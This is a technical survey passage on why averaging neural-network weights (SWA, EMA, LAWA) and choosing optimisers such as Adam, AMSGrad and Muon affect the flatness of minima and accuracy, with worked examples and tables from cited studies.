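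They proved that, under certain conditions, the average of the SGD weights shifts to the gentle side of such a valley. To see why, suppose the loss has its minimum at 0, with a slope of 1 to the right and 10 to the left, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step on the gentle side moves the weight left by 0.1, while a step on the steep side moves it right by 1. A weight that starts at 0.95 takes ten steps to reach −0.05, then jumps back to 0.95. The average of the eleven positions is 0.45, which is on the gentle side.

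The averaged weight, 0.45, has a training loss of 0.45, compared with 0 at the minimum. Suppose the test loss has the same shape but is shifted by 0.2, with left and right equally likely. At the training minimum, the test loss is then either 2 or 0.2, with a mean of 1.1. At 0.45, it is either 0.25 or 0.65, with a mean of 0.45. The averaged weight therefore has a lower test loss on average, despite its higher training loss. The training loss is also flatter there when averaged over both directions. A move of 0.1 raises it by an average of 0.55 from the minimum, but by an average of 0 from 0.45.

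To look for this pattern in real networks, He and colleagues continued training from SWA solutions, using SGD with a small learning rate until they reached a nearby point of lower loss. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, training accuracy rose from 94.98% to 97.52% while test accuracy fell from 78.94% to 78.29%. Two other networks showed the same pattern, and in one of them test accuracy fell by about four points. On the line between the SWA and SGD solutions, the SWA solution lay towards the side where the loss rises more gently.

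It is less clear how much of SWA's benefit comes from asymmetry. He and colleagues found asymmetric directions by drawing random vectors with only positive entries, and noted that vectors with entries of both signs usually showed no asymmetry. The trace of the Hessian averages over directions with mixed signs, so it may barely reflect the asymmetry. Batch normalisation seems to be one cause of the asymmetry. When they averaged only the batch-normalisation parameters, 1.41% of the total, test accuracy improved more than when they averaged an equal number of other weights. They described this finding as preliminary.

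### The high learning rate during averaging

The shift towards the gentle side depends on the learning rate. In the example above, a rate of 0.01 would put the average at 0.045 instead of 0.45. This complicates a typical comparison of SWA with ordinary training, because SWA both averages the weights and keeps the learning rate high at a stage when ordinary training cuts it.

A high learning rate can flatten a network without averaging, because it lowers the maximum curvature at which training is stable. An averaged network may therefore have a lower top eigenvalue only because the run it is compared with cut its learning rate. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026) describes a method that steers gradient descent towards flatter minima by changing only the step size, not the loss or the direction of each step.

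Nitanda, Kikuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Why is parameter averaging beneficial in SGD?*, explain how the two effects fit together. SGD on a loss f behaves roughly like descent on a blurred version of f, in which each point takes the average loss over a cloud of nearby points. The gradient noise determines the shape of the cloud and the learning rate η determines its size. The blurred loss is approximately

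f(v) + ½η² · Tr(HC),

where C is the covariance matrix of the noise. The second term penalises curvature along the noisy directions, and doubling the learning rate makes this penalty four times as large. Blurring can also erase a dip in the loss that is narrower than the cloud. On this account, the high learning rate steers training towards a flat valley, and averaging locates the centre of the blurred valley, which individual checkpoints keep missing.

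Their experiments partly separate the effect of averaging from that of a higher learning rate. A 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 reached 80.8% accuracy with ordinary SGD and three cuts in the learning rate. Averaging the weights over the last 100 epochs under the same schedule gave 82.1%. Averaging with only one cut, which left the learning rate 25 times higher during those epochs, gave 82.9%. Averaging also accounted for most of the gain in the other two networks they tried on CIFAR-100.

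These results measure accuracy, so they don't show which of the two changes makes a network flatter. Comparing eigenvalues would show this only if the comparison included both a single checkpoint from the same run and a branch of that run with a reduced learning rate.

### Averaging resembles learning-rate decay

Suppose SGD takes k steps from w₀ at a constant learning rate η, with gradients g₁ to gₖ, and someone averages the weights after each step. The first step affects all k sets of weights, the second affects k − 1 of them, and the last affects only one. The average is therefore

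w₀ − η[g₁ + ((k − 1)/k)g₂ + … + (1/k)gₖ].

Averaging the weights reached after each of four steps scales the successive gradients by 1, ¾, ½ and ¼. A run whose learning rate fell linearly would reach the same point if its gradients were the same.

Sandler and colleagues derived equivalent learning rate schedules for several kinds of averaging. Averaging two checkpoints k steps apart is like halving the learning rate for those k steps. Taking an exponential moving average (EMA) is like leaving the learning rate almost unchanged for older steps and tapering it towards zero for the most recent ones.

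A run with a real decay schedule passes through different points, so its gradients differ too. To test how much this matters, Sandler and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and branched off short runs with the matching schedules. The branches' accuracy stayed close to that of the averaged networks, although the weights ended up some distance apart.

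Averaging has an advantage over learning rate decay because it doesn't slow the main run. Sandler and colleagues simulated a loss with a steep direction (curvature 1) and a shallow one (curvature 0.015). Lowering the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.02 reduced the noise but slowed progress along the shallow direction. Keeping the rate at 0.05 and taking an EMA reduced the noise without the slowdown.

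### The river valley

Researchers who train language models often describe this mixture of steep and shallow directions as a river valley. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes steep hillsides with a river between them that runs gently downhill. The simplest case is the loss L = ½γx² − y, where x runs across the valley, y runs along the river, and γ sets how steep the hillsides are.

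Each step of SGD moves the weights downstream by an amount set by the learning rate, η. Noise keeps them bouncing between the hillsides, which adds to the loss in proportion to η. A high learning rate therefore moves the weights downstream quickly, but the added loss hides some of this progress. When the learning rate falls near the end of training, the weights drop towards the river and the loss falls sharply. Averaging the weights has much the same effect, because positions on opposite hillsides cancel out.

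Wen and colleagues tested this valley picture on a language model with 124 million weights. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate, as it would between opposite sides of a valley. It fell steadily along the line from the start to the end of a learning-rate decay phase.

In *Extra-Merge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same dip between neighbouring checkpoints. When they replaced each checkpoint with an average of the latest eight, the dip disappeared and the loss fell steadily from one average to the next. This is good evidence that averaging removes the sideways movement. They also reported that five consecutive averages lay almost on a straight line, with over 94% of their variance along one direction. This is weaker evidence because neighbouring averages share seven of their eight checkpoints, and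 a pure random walk in many dimensions, averaged the same way, would give about 96%.

*Trajectory Soup* (2026) notes that LAWA's gains in language models are larger with high learning rates and well-spaced checkpoints, which also fits this picture. A higher rate pushes the weights further up the hillsides, and checkpoints taken too close together tend to be on the same one.

If averaging and learning-rate decay both remove the loss due to bouncing, doing one should leave little for the other to remove. Song, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Through the River* with Schedule-Free AdamW, an optimiser that builds an average into its own updates. This avoids storing a separate running average, which takes over 16 GB of memory for an 8-billion-parameter model. A short decay phase sharply lowered the loss of a model trained with ordinary AdamW but hardly changed the loss of one trained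 with Schedule-Free AdamW. With badly chosen momentum settings, the decay phase helped the Schedule-Free version too.

Lower loss in a river valley need not mean lower curvature. Song and colleagues illustrate the valley with the two-weight model from the discussion of rescaling, plus a term that slowly decreases as w₁ grows:

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² + log(1 + e^(−w₁)).

The river is the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and downstream is the direction of larger w₁. The curvature across the river is roughly w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 further downstream at (4, 0.25). In this example, training makes progress by moving into a narrower part of the valley, and averaging doesn't prevent that.

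The averaging window has to be limited. In the same example, the average of (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) is (2.5, 0.625), which lies off the river because the river bends. Its loss is about 0.24, compared with 0.02 at the later point. Even on a straight river, an average over a long window lags behind the current weights.

### Averaging stays within one basin

Averaging fails when the saved weights lie in different basins. The loss L = (x² − 1)² has minima at x = 1 and x = −1, but their average, x = 0, is the top of the barrier between them. Checkpoints from late in a single run normally lie in the same basin. Izmailov and colleagues found no barrier between their SWA and SGD solutions and concluded that SWA reaches a flatter region of the same basin. The SWA solution often had a slightly higher training loss than the SGD solution, so it need not be a minimum.

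Because the networks stay close together, averaging their weights is also similar to averaging their predictions, as an ensemble does. If network i has weights w̄ + Δᵢ, where w̄ is the average, then to first order its prediction differs from that of the averaged network by ∇f(w̄)·Δᵢ, where f is the prediction. The Δᵢ sum to zero, so these differences cancel in the ensemble, leaving only terms of order Δ². In a test on CIFAR-100, successive networks in a run gave the same label to at most 87.3% of the test images, while the ensemble and the averaged network agreed on 95.3%. Ensembles are often more accurate than their members, so SWA can gain accuracy in this way even where the curvature stays the same.

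## Measured flatness and accuracy of averaged networks

Averaging can raise accuracy without changing curvature, so the two need to be measured separately. Many studies report the accuracy of averaged networks, but far fewer report their curvature.

### The original SWA experiments

Izmailov and colleagues tested SWA on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In the CIFAR experiments, they gave each network a budget, the number of epochs beyond which ordinary SGD brought no further improvement. They ran SWA either within this budget or with up to 50% more epochs. On CIFAR-100, the mean test accuracies over three runs were:

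| Network | SGD | SWA, same budget | SWA, 1.5 budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 72.55% | 73.91% | 74.27% |
| 164-layer ResNet | 78.49% | 79.77% | 80.35% |
| WideResNet | 80.82% | 81.46% | 82.15% |
| PyramidNet | 83.41% | not reported | 84.16% |

The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, about 0.3 points within the same budget. On ImageNet, running SWA for ten more epochs on three downloaded, fully trained networks raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points. This gain is measured against the networks as downloaded, so part of it may come from the extra training.

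SWA was also about as accurate as an ensemble of 6 to 12 networks saved along a single run. With the same amount of training, its accuracy was slightly higher than the ensemble's on CIFAR-10 and up to 0.8 points lower on CIFAR-100. This fits the idea that averaging weights approximates averaging predictions.

The evidence for flatness comes from plots for only two networks, compared with eight networks for the accuracy claim. Izmailov and colleagues plotted the loss along the line between the SGD and SWA solutions for the 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and for VGG-16, and along random directions only for the ResNet. Such plots can exaggerate width, and the study did not include any Hessian eigenvalues.

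### Eigenvalues with and without averaging

Kaddour and colleagues measured the top eigenvalue directly for a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and a graph network, which processes data made of nodes and links, on OGB-Code2, where the task is to summarize Python code. For ordinary training, SWA, SAM, and an average of the weights along a SAM run, they computed the eigenvalue on each batch of training data and took the median. The table also shows the test results from their benchmark as changes from the baseline.

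| | Baseline | SWA | SAM | Averaged SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, top eigenvalue | 673 | 265 | 237 | 117 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy (%) | 80.93 | +1.62 | +1.82 | +2.24 |
| Code2, top eigenvalue | 16.65 | 16.79 | 11.31 | 9.96 |
| Code2, F1 score | 15.73 | +0.83 | +0.57 | +1.10 |

On CIFAR-100, SWA cut the top eigenvalue by about 60%, almost as much as SAM did, without SAM's extra computation. The SWA network averaged weights from the baseline's own run, so the drop can't be due to a difference in learning rates between two runs.

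The averaged network's lower eigenvalue could still come partly from the learning rate within that run. In the benchmark, averaging for this network began 60% of the way through training, when the learning rate was still about a third of its peak. Training at a higher rate is stable only at lower curvature, so a single checkpoint from that stage might also have had a lower eigenvalue than the final one. Kaddour and colleagues did not report eigenvalues for such checkpoints.

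Weight size could also explain the lower eigenvalue, since the eigenvalues were not adjusted for it. If every layer fed into batch normalisation, a 59% larger weight norm would be enough to lower the eigenvalue from 673 to 265.

The SAM results are better evidence that averaging itself can reduce curvature. With the benchmark settings, averaging covered only the last 10% of the SAM run, when the learning rate was below 3% of its peak. The norm of the weights should hardly change in that time at so low a rate, yet averaging halved the top eigenvalue, from 237 to 117.

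On Code2, SWA left the top eigenvalue almost unchanged but raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.83 points. SAM lowered the eigenvalue by a third but raised the score by less. So in this case a lower top eigenvalue was not needed for a gain and did not predict which method gained more. Along the line between the baseline and SWA solutions, the Code2 plots showed a steep rise in loss next to the baseline and a flatter region around the SWA solution. This was misleading, because the two solutions had almost equal top eigenvalues.

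SAM's solution on Code2 was a saddle point, not a minimum. Its Hessian had many clearly negative eigenvalues as well as positive ones, so the loss curved upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Averaging the weights along the SAM run moved the network away from the saddle, lowered the eigenvalue a little further and gave the best score of the four.

### Accuracy across 42 tasks

Kaddour and colleagues went on to compare the methods on 42 combinations of task and network, with at least three runs of each. They used held-out data to choose when averaging should start and how large SAM's neighbourhood should be. Taking simple means of their results, in points of whatever metric each task uses, gives:

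| Type of task | Number | Mean change, SWA | Mean change, SAM | Tasks where SWA did worse than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 8 | +0.5 | +0.7 | 3 |
| Learning from unlabelled images | 12 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 3 |
| Language | 10 | 0.0 | +0.5 | 4 |
| Graphs | 12 | +0.5 | +0.1 | 2 |

SWA did best on graph tasks, where its largest gain was 1.90 points in predicting the properties of molecules. It was least useful for language tasks, where the only gain clearly larger than the standard error was 0.40 points on a set of trivia questions. In image classification, two convolutional networks gained 1.62 and 1.88 points on CIFAR-100, but a vision transformer lost 0.12.

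They concluded that SWA doesn't work well with transformers. However, the transformers in these experiments all started from pretrained weights, so the problem may be fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change the weights so little that averaging checkpoints has little noise to cancel. The similarity of the outputs supports this. On a scale where 1 means equivalent outputs, the SWA and baseline versions of one fine-tuned language model scored 0.9997 on the training data. The two versions of the Code2 network, which gained from SWA, scored 0.85.

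This can't be the whole explanation, because MLP-Mixer, an image network that is not a transformer, also started from pretrained weights and gained 0.45 points on CIFAR-100. In the same language model, averaging lowered the training loss but raised the test loss.

Kaddour and colleagues describe the payoffs from flat-minima methods as asymmetric, with a worst result of −0.30 points and a best of +2.60. The best result belongs to averaged SAM, but −0.30 is the worst result only for SWA on its own, on a test of sentiment in film reviews. Their tables contain three larger losses:

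- Averaged SAM lost 0.46 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.
- SAM lost 0.33 points on one of the molecule tasks.
- SAM lost 0.31 points on predicting citations between papers.

After these corrections, all the losses are still small compared with the largest gains. But in a test outside the 42 tasks, SAM lost 2.29 points and SWA gained 0.57 points when a 34-layer image network was trained with AdamW instead of SGD. This test was run only once, and SAM was not tuned for it.

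SWA's benefit also varied a lot with the training set-up. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, SWA raised accuracy by only 0.13 points with basic data augmentation (random crops and flips). A more elaborate augmentation scheme lowered the baseline accuracy from 76.4% to 67.6%, and SWA then added 3.03 points. A large gain from SWA may therefore come partly from compensating for a poorly chosen training recipe.

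### When to stop averaging

In the basic set-up, Kaddour and colleagues also tried holding the learning rate at 0.05 for the last quarter of training, following the original SWA recipe. This made SWA 0.66 points worse than averaging over the ordinary decaying schedule. Nitanda and colleagues, however, found that a higher rate during averaging helped in a 50-layer network. Izmailov and colleagues got their best results with a rate between the highest and lowest rates in the ordinary schedule, and used 0.01 for some networks and 0.05 for others.

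The learning rate also helps to explain a disagreement about EMA. Izmailov and colleagues found that EMA did no better than ordinary SGD by the end of training. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, found consistent gains, but they stopped training earlier. When the learning rate approaches zero, the weights stop moving, and the average of recent weights equals the current weights. An EMA can therefore differ from the final network only if it is taken while the learning rate is still fairly high.

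They trained each network with a smoothly falling learning rate, kept running averages of its weights and used held-out data to choose the stopping point, which always came before three quarters of the planned epochs. Accuracy gains over the fully trained SGD network ranged from 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 to 1.9 on Tiny ImageNet. SWA gave similar gains, and neither kind of average was clearly better. Test loss fell by more than one might expect from the accuracy gains, for example from 1.77 to 1.13 for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100.

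Morales-Brotons and colleagues credit these gains to lower noise and to the regularising effect of a high learning rate. They also trained on a version of CIFAR-100 in which about 40% of the training labels were wrong. The averaged network peaked at 65.2% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, then fell to 55.5% as the learning rate dropped and the network memorised the wrong labels. Much of the benefit came from stopping before memorisation, which averaging made possible by producing a usable network while the learning rate was still high.

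### Averaging checkpoints of language models

Averaging did better in tests on transformers trained from scratch than in the fine-tuning tests. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* added LAWA and EMA to NadamW, a variant of Adam, on seven tasks from a benchmark for training algorithms. The tasks included translation, speech recognition and image classification, but not language model pretraining. On average, training with averaging reached the benchmark's target scores in 78% of the steps needed without it. The estimated compute for the whole set of tasks fell from 636 GPU-hours to 548 with LAWA and 540 with EMA.

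Averaging improved final scores only slightly, most clearly in translation. The improvement depended on the learning-rate schedule. For one speech-recognition model, averaging helped a lot when the learning rate stayed high and very little when it fell to zero. Replacing a falling learning rate with averaging gave worse results on every task except medical scan reconstruction, where results varied widely between runs. Averaging therefore seems most useful for getting a good model before training finishes.

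Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, found that the amount of averaging has to match the schedule. They trained language models with 286 million weights, using a small open-source training program called NanoChat. They then moved the final weights only part of the way towards the average of the last eight checkpoints:

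w = (1 − α)·w_last + α·w̄.

Setting α = 0 keeps the last checkpoint and α = 1 gives LAWA. Under a quadratic model of the loss, the expected change in loss is

α(lag − noise) + ½α²c.

Here "noise" is the benefit of cancelling random error in the last checkpoint, and "lag" is the harm from moving back towards older weights. The constant c is the expected squared distance between the last checkpoint and the average, weighted by curvature. If noise exceeds lag, a little averaging always helps, but the α² term can make full averaging harmful.

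Loss is measured in bits per byte, the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text. With the standard schedule, in which the learning rate falls to 5% of its peak, α = 0.40 worked best, lowering the loss by 0.00079 compared with no averaging. Full averaging (LAWA) raised it by 0.00073.

Keeping the learning rate at or above 15% of its peak raised the loss of the last checkpoint by 0.0038 but lowered the loss of a partly averaged model (α = 0.55) by 0.0008. The direction of this effect fits the simplest theoretical case, where the average covers the weights just before and after one noisy step. In that case, the best step size is 1/(1 − α/2) times the best size without averaging, so full averaging (α = 1) doubles it.

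In a larger, 22-layer model, the higher learning rate and partial averaging together lowered the loss by only about 0.09%, from 0.7202 to 0.7196. All three runs improved, so the effect is probably real.

*Trajectory Soup* examines mid-training, in which a pretrained model trains further on specialised data. Its main model has 7.9 billion weights, of which 1.3 billion are active for each token (a word or part of a word). Averaging good checkpoints from a single run gave a mean score of 68.55 over a range of benchmarks. Splitting the same training budget between several runs and averaging the best checkpoints from each gave 68.72. The score was 68.96 when every run had the full budget.

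These gains are small, and they are over ordinary checkpoint averaging, not over an unaveraged model. Each score is also the best of several configurations. But the results fit the theory that averaging works by cancelling errors, because pairs of runs gained more from averaging when they had moved in less similar directions. The correlation between similarity of direction and gain was −0.80.

Developers of large models have had mixed results:

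- *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers averaged the last six pretraining checkpoints, with more weight on recent ones. The result was consistently stronger than any single checkpoint among the six.
- *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports 22 averages of checkpoints from the end of training, when the learning rate was falling. None was better across the board than the single checkpoint that the developers had already chosen.

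The second result is unsurprising if a falling learning rate has already removed most of the noise.

### Evidence about curvature since 2024

Work on language models offers little direct evidence that averaging makes them flatter. *A.X K2 Technical Report* states that averaging tends to reach a flatter region, but gives no curvature measurement in its account of the method. In their main experiments, Ousherovitch and Wang and *Trajectory Soup* measure loss and benchmark scores, and both analyses assume a quadratic loss, which has constant curvature. *QAM* (2026) sets the weights for combining checkpoints without estimating the Hessian.

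However, the results of Ousherovitch and Wang give indirect evidence about curvature. They found that the validation loss follows a parabola as α goes from 0 to 1. A parabola fitted to the published changes at α = 0, 0.40 and 1 predicts an improvement of 0.00072 at α = 0.55, close to the measured 0.00071. A parabola has the same second derivative everywhere, so the last checkpoint and the average differ in loss but have about the same curvature along the line joining them. This is only one of millions of directions, but it is the one in which averaging moves the weights.

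Some recent claims about flatness still rely on plots. *Switch EMA* (2024) proposes replacing the training weights with their running average at regular intervals, and judges flatness from one-dimensional plots of the loss. Morales-Brotons and colleagues tried a similar replacement and found no benefit, because noisy SGD updates soon undid the improvement.

*Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (2024) measures flatness directly, although flatness was not its main subject. It reports the Hessian norm, the size of the largest eigenvalue, for a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of simple clothing images. Over 48 independent runs, the norm reached 3 × 10⁷ at random starting weights, was much smaller after 15 epochs of training with Adam, and was smallest after SWA over five epochs.

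This result supports the claim that averaged networks are flatter, and the number of runs makes it unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because it includes no unaveraged network from the end of the SWA phase. It also doesn't adjust for weight size. Adding random noise to the SWA weights raised the Hessian norm significantly, so the low curvature did not extend far from the averaged solution.

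## Which curvature Adam, AMSGrad and Muon limit

Switching optimisers, unlike averaging weights, changes the training run itself, including the curvature at which training becomes unstable. For Adam and its variant AMSGrad, this limit applies to preconditioned sharpness, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian after the optimiser's rescaling of each parameter. The top eigenvalue of the Hessian itself can therefore grow very large without exceeding the limit. Muon, a newer optimiser, can train above even that limit.

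### Adam and AMSGrad

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. If g(t) is the weight's gradient at step t, they are

m(t) = β₁m(t − 1) + (1 − β₁)g(t),

v(t) = β₂v(t − 1) + (1 − β₂)g(t)²,

and the weight moves by −ηm(t)/(√v(t) + ε).

The first average, m, smooths the gradient, much as momentum does. The square root of the second, v, is the typical size of recent gradients, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With the default settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m averages over about the last 10 steps and v over about the last 1,000. Because the update divides m by √v, a weight with a steady gradient moves by about η per step whether that gradient is 0.001 or 10.

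The division can also move a weight in the wrong direction. Suppose the gradient is 3 on every third step and −1 on the other two. The average gradient is positive, so the weight should move down. If β₁ and β₂ are both zero, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so in every three steps the weight moves down by η once and up by η twice. Setting β₂ close to 1 fixes this example, because all three gradients are then divided by nearly the same number. But Reddi, Kale and Kumar proved in 2018 that for any fixed settings with β₁ < √β₂, there is a convex problem on which Adam does not converge to the best solution.

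They proposed AMSGrad as the repair. It divides by the largest value that v has reached so far:

v̂(t) = max(v̂(t − 1), v(t)),

and the weight moves by −ηm(t)/(√v̂(t) + ε). Yao, Giner and colleagues (2020), in *Almost exact energies for the Gaussian-2 set*, give the update in this form and use it to optimise electron orbitals in quantum chemistry. In the example above, v̂ stays at 9 after the first large gradient. The weight then moves down by η and up by η/3 twice, which is the right direction overall. The purpose of the change was convergence, not flatness.

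A single large gradient can have a lasting effect under AMSGrad. Suppose a weight's gradients are all 0.1 except for one of 10, and β₂ is 0.999. The large gradient raises v from 0.01 to about 0.11. Adam's v then falls back toward 0.01, with the excess halving about every 700 steps, while AMSGrad's v̂ stays at 0.11. After 5,000 steps, √v is 0.103 and √v̂ is 0.332, so Adam's step per unit gradient is about 3.2 times AMSGrad's.

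The difference grows when β₂ is lower. Developers of large models often use β₂ = 0.95 (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026, *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*). At that setting, the same large gradient would raise v to about 5 and leave AMSGrad's steps about 22 times smaller than before, while Adam's steps would return to their earlier size within a few hundred iterations.

### The adaptive edge of stability

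For one weight with curvature λ, Adam behaves like momentum with a learning rate of η/(√v + ε), so its stability depends on λ/(√v + ε). With many weights, let dᵢ be the value of √v + ε for weight i. Dividing the Hessian entry for weights i and j by √(dᵢdⱼ) gives the preconditioned Hessian, whose top eigenvalue is the preconditioned sharpness.

The limit on preconditioned sharpness follows from the limit for momentum, which is 3.8/η in the Polyak form with a setting of 0.9. Adam multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β₁ = 0.1 before adding it to the average. This is the same as using the Polyak form with a tenth of the learning rate, so the limit becomes 38/η. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive a more general limit that includes weight decay of strength γ:

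(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁).

Weight decay barely matters here. With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, it lowers the limit from 38,000 to 37,998.

In 2022, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues found that Adam trains at this limit, a regime they named the adaptive edge of stability. Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, saw the same behaviour in a small image network trained on its full dataset, where Adam's preconditioned sharpness oscillated around the threshold. (They write the threshold as 3.8/η, which is equivalent if the factor of 0.1 goes into the preconditioner.)

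The raw curvature can keep growing in this regime. When gradient descent becomes unstable, the oscillations push the weights towards lower curvature. Adam can also regain stability because the oscillations enlarge the gradients, which raises v and shrinks the steps. With η = 0.001 and √v = 0.1, a single weight stays stable up to a curvature of 38 × 0.1/0.001 = 3,800. If oscillations double the typical gradient, it stays stable up to 7,600 once v has adjusted. Training can therefore move into sharper regions without exceeding the limit on preconditioned sharpness.

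The same calculation suggests that AMSGrad allows higher raw curvature than Adam. In the example with one large gradient, the curvature limit 5,000 steps later is about 3,900 under Adam and 12,600 under AMSGrad. AMSGrad's v̂ can never fall, so at a fixed learning rate its limit cannot fall either, whereas Adam's limit falls again as the gradients shrink.

This is an inference from the stability condition, not a measurement, and it has two weaknesses:

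- It compares the optimisers at the same learning rate. Someone who tunes the learning rate separately for each might give AMSGrad a higher one, which would cancel some or all of the difference.
- A higher limit permits sharper minima but does not force training to reach them.

Still, the stability limit gives no reason to expect flatter minima from AMSGrad, and if anything suggests sharper ones. Kalra et al. and Čović et al. measured Adam but not AMSGrad, so tests of AMSGrad in networks for molecular simulations are more direct evidence.

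Preconditioned sharpness also depends on the scale of the weights, though less than raw curvature does. In a layer followed by batch normalisation, doubling the weights halves the gradients and divides the curvature by four. √v also halves once it has adjusted to the smaller gradients, so preconditioned sharpness falls by half.

### Curvature during language-model training

Computing the top eigenvalue for a large language model is impractical, partly because the fast attention code used in training often doesn't support second derivatives. Kalra and colleagues instead measure critical sharpness, defined as 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. To find η_c, they take the step's direction from training and double or halve a trial learning rate until the loss crosses its current value, then narrow the range by repeatedly halving it. This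 usually takes five or six loss evaluations.

If the loss is roughly quadratic, critical sharpness is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian, with the most weight on directions where the rescaled gradient is large. Critical sharpness therefore cannot exceed preconditioned sharpness, and equals it only if the whole step lies along the direction with the largest eigenvalue. Momentum makes this relation approximate for Adam.

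Kalra and colleagues first measured both quantities in GPT-style models trained with AdamW. Preconditioned sharpness fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed at the stability limit while the rate was constant, and rose when the rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed a similar path but stayed somewhat below the limit.

They then measured critical sharpness in saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. Its developers trained it on 4 trillion tokens with a gradually falling learning rate, and then on 50 billion tokens of selected data while the rate fell to zero. Critical sharpness dropped quickly at the start and then rose throughout both stages. The theory predicts this rise, because a falling learning rate raises the stability limit. A large model can therefore be sharper by this measure at the end of training than it was earlier in the run.

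In the smaller models that Zhou and colleagues trained with AdamW, by contrast, the width of the loss basin after the early drop in sharpness depended on the batch size. In plots of the loss along a random direction, a model with 170 million weights had a wider basin when trained with batches of 0.49 million tokens than with batches of 7.8 million.

They explain this with a model in which the gradient noise is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. More noise pushes training towards wider basins but keeps it from reaching as low a loss, so a wider basin can come with a worse training loss.

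These results are compatible with the OLMo-2 measurements. Zhou and colleagues held the learning rate constant after warm-up, so the stability limit stayed fixed, whereas OLMo-2's limit rose as its learning rate fell. The measures also differ, because a measurement along a random direction mostly reflects average raw curvature, while critical sharpness reflects the curvature along the optimiser's step.

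### The form of sharpness that Adam reduces

The stability limit only caps curvature, and gradient noise can reduce curvature even when it is already well below that limit. A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, so its minima form a connected surface. Once the weights reach this surface, noise keeps them moving, and over many steps they drift along it towards flatter regions. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) proved in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* that Adam drifts towards a different kind of flatness than SGD does.

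Their clearest result concerns label noise, where each training target receives a fresh random error at every step. The gradient noise for weight i then has variance αHᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is that weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian and α depends on the size of the errors. Earlier researchers had shown that SGD reduces the trace, ΣHᵢᵢ, in this setting. Under Adam, v settles at αHᵢᵢ, so Adam divides by √(αHᵢᵢ). The pressure to reduce each Hᵢᵢ is divided by the same amount. Since the derivative of √h is 1/(2√h), this amounts to reducing

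Σ√Hᵢᵢ,

which Li and colleagues write as tr(Diag(H)^½).

For a given trace, this sum is smaller when the curvature is concentrated in a few weights. Suppose one minimum has diagonal entries of 100 and 0, and another has entries of 49 and 36. The traces are 100 and 85, so SGD is biased towards the second. The sums of square roots are 10 and 13, so Adam is biased towards the first.

Which minimum Adam tends to reach also depends on how the steep directions line up with individual weights. Rotating the first minimum by 45 degrees changes its diagonal entries to 50 and 50. The trace is still 100, but the sum of their square roots rises from 10 to 14.1.

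This form of sharpness also depends on the scale of the weights. In the two-weight model from the discussion of rescaling, it equals |w₁| + |w₂| at any minimum with positive curvature in both weights. It is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and 10.1 at (10, 0.1), although the model computes the same function at both points.

The proof holds under fairly restrictive conditions. Training must already be close to the surface of minima, the learning rate η must be small, and there can be no weight decay, so the result does not cover AdamW. β₁ must stay below a fixed value such as 0.9, and 1 − β₂ must shrink in proportion to η² as η falls. With common settings of η = 0.001 and β₂ = 0.999, 1 − β₂ is 1,000 times η², so v adapts much faster than it would if the two were of similar size. Li and colleagues leave other ways of scaling β₂ for future work.

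When the constant ε is large compared with the gradient noise, Adam divides every gradient by nearly the same number. Expanding the paper's formula for this case gives a quantity proportional to the ordinary trace, so Adam then reduces the same sharpness as SGD.

The proof doesn't cover AMSGrad, because AMSGrad uses the maximum that a running average has reached, not the running average itself. But once v̂ stops growing, AMSGrad is SGD with momentum and a fixed step size for each weight. The same reasoning then suggests that AMSGrad reduces ΣHᵢᵢ/√v̂ᵢ, a weighted trace of the Hessian. Weights that once had large gradients count for less in this sum, so AMSGrad would tend less to flatten the loss along them.

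### When each form of flatness helps

Li and colleagues tested their theory on two problems with known solutions. The first was a regression with 10,000 coefficients, of which only 50 were non-zero. The model wrote each coefficient as u² − v², where u and v are trainable weights. Here, minimising the trace is the same as minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while minimising Adam's form of sharpness is the same as minimising the sum of the square roots of those absolute values, which more strongly favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients.

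Adam recovered the solution from less data than SGD. Its test loss dropped suddenly towards zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually as the dataset grew. Li and colleagues also tried versions of Adam that divide by v raised to a power λ instead of by its square root. Even with a small λ, the test loss dropped as suddenly as under Adam. The form of sharpness alone doesn't easily explain this, because with a small λ, training reduces almost the same quantity as under SGD.

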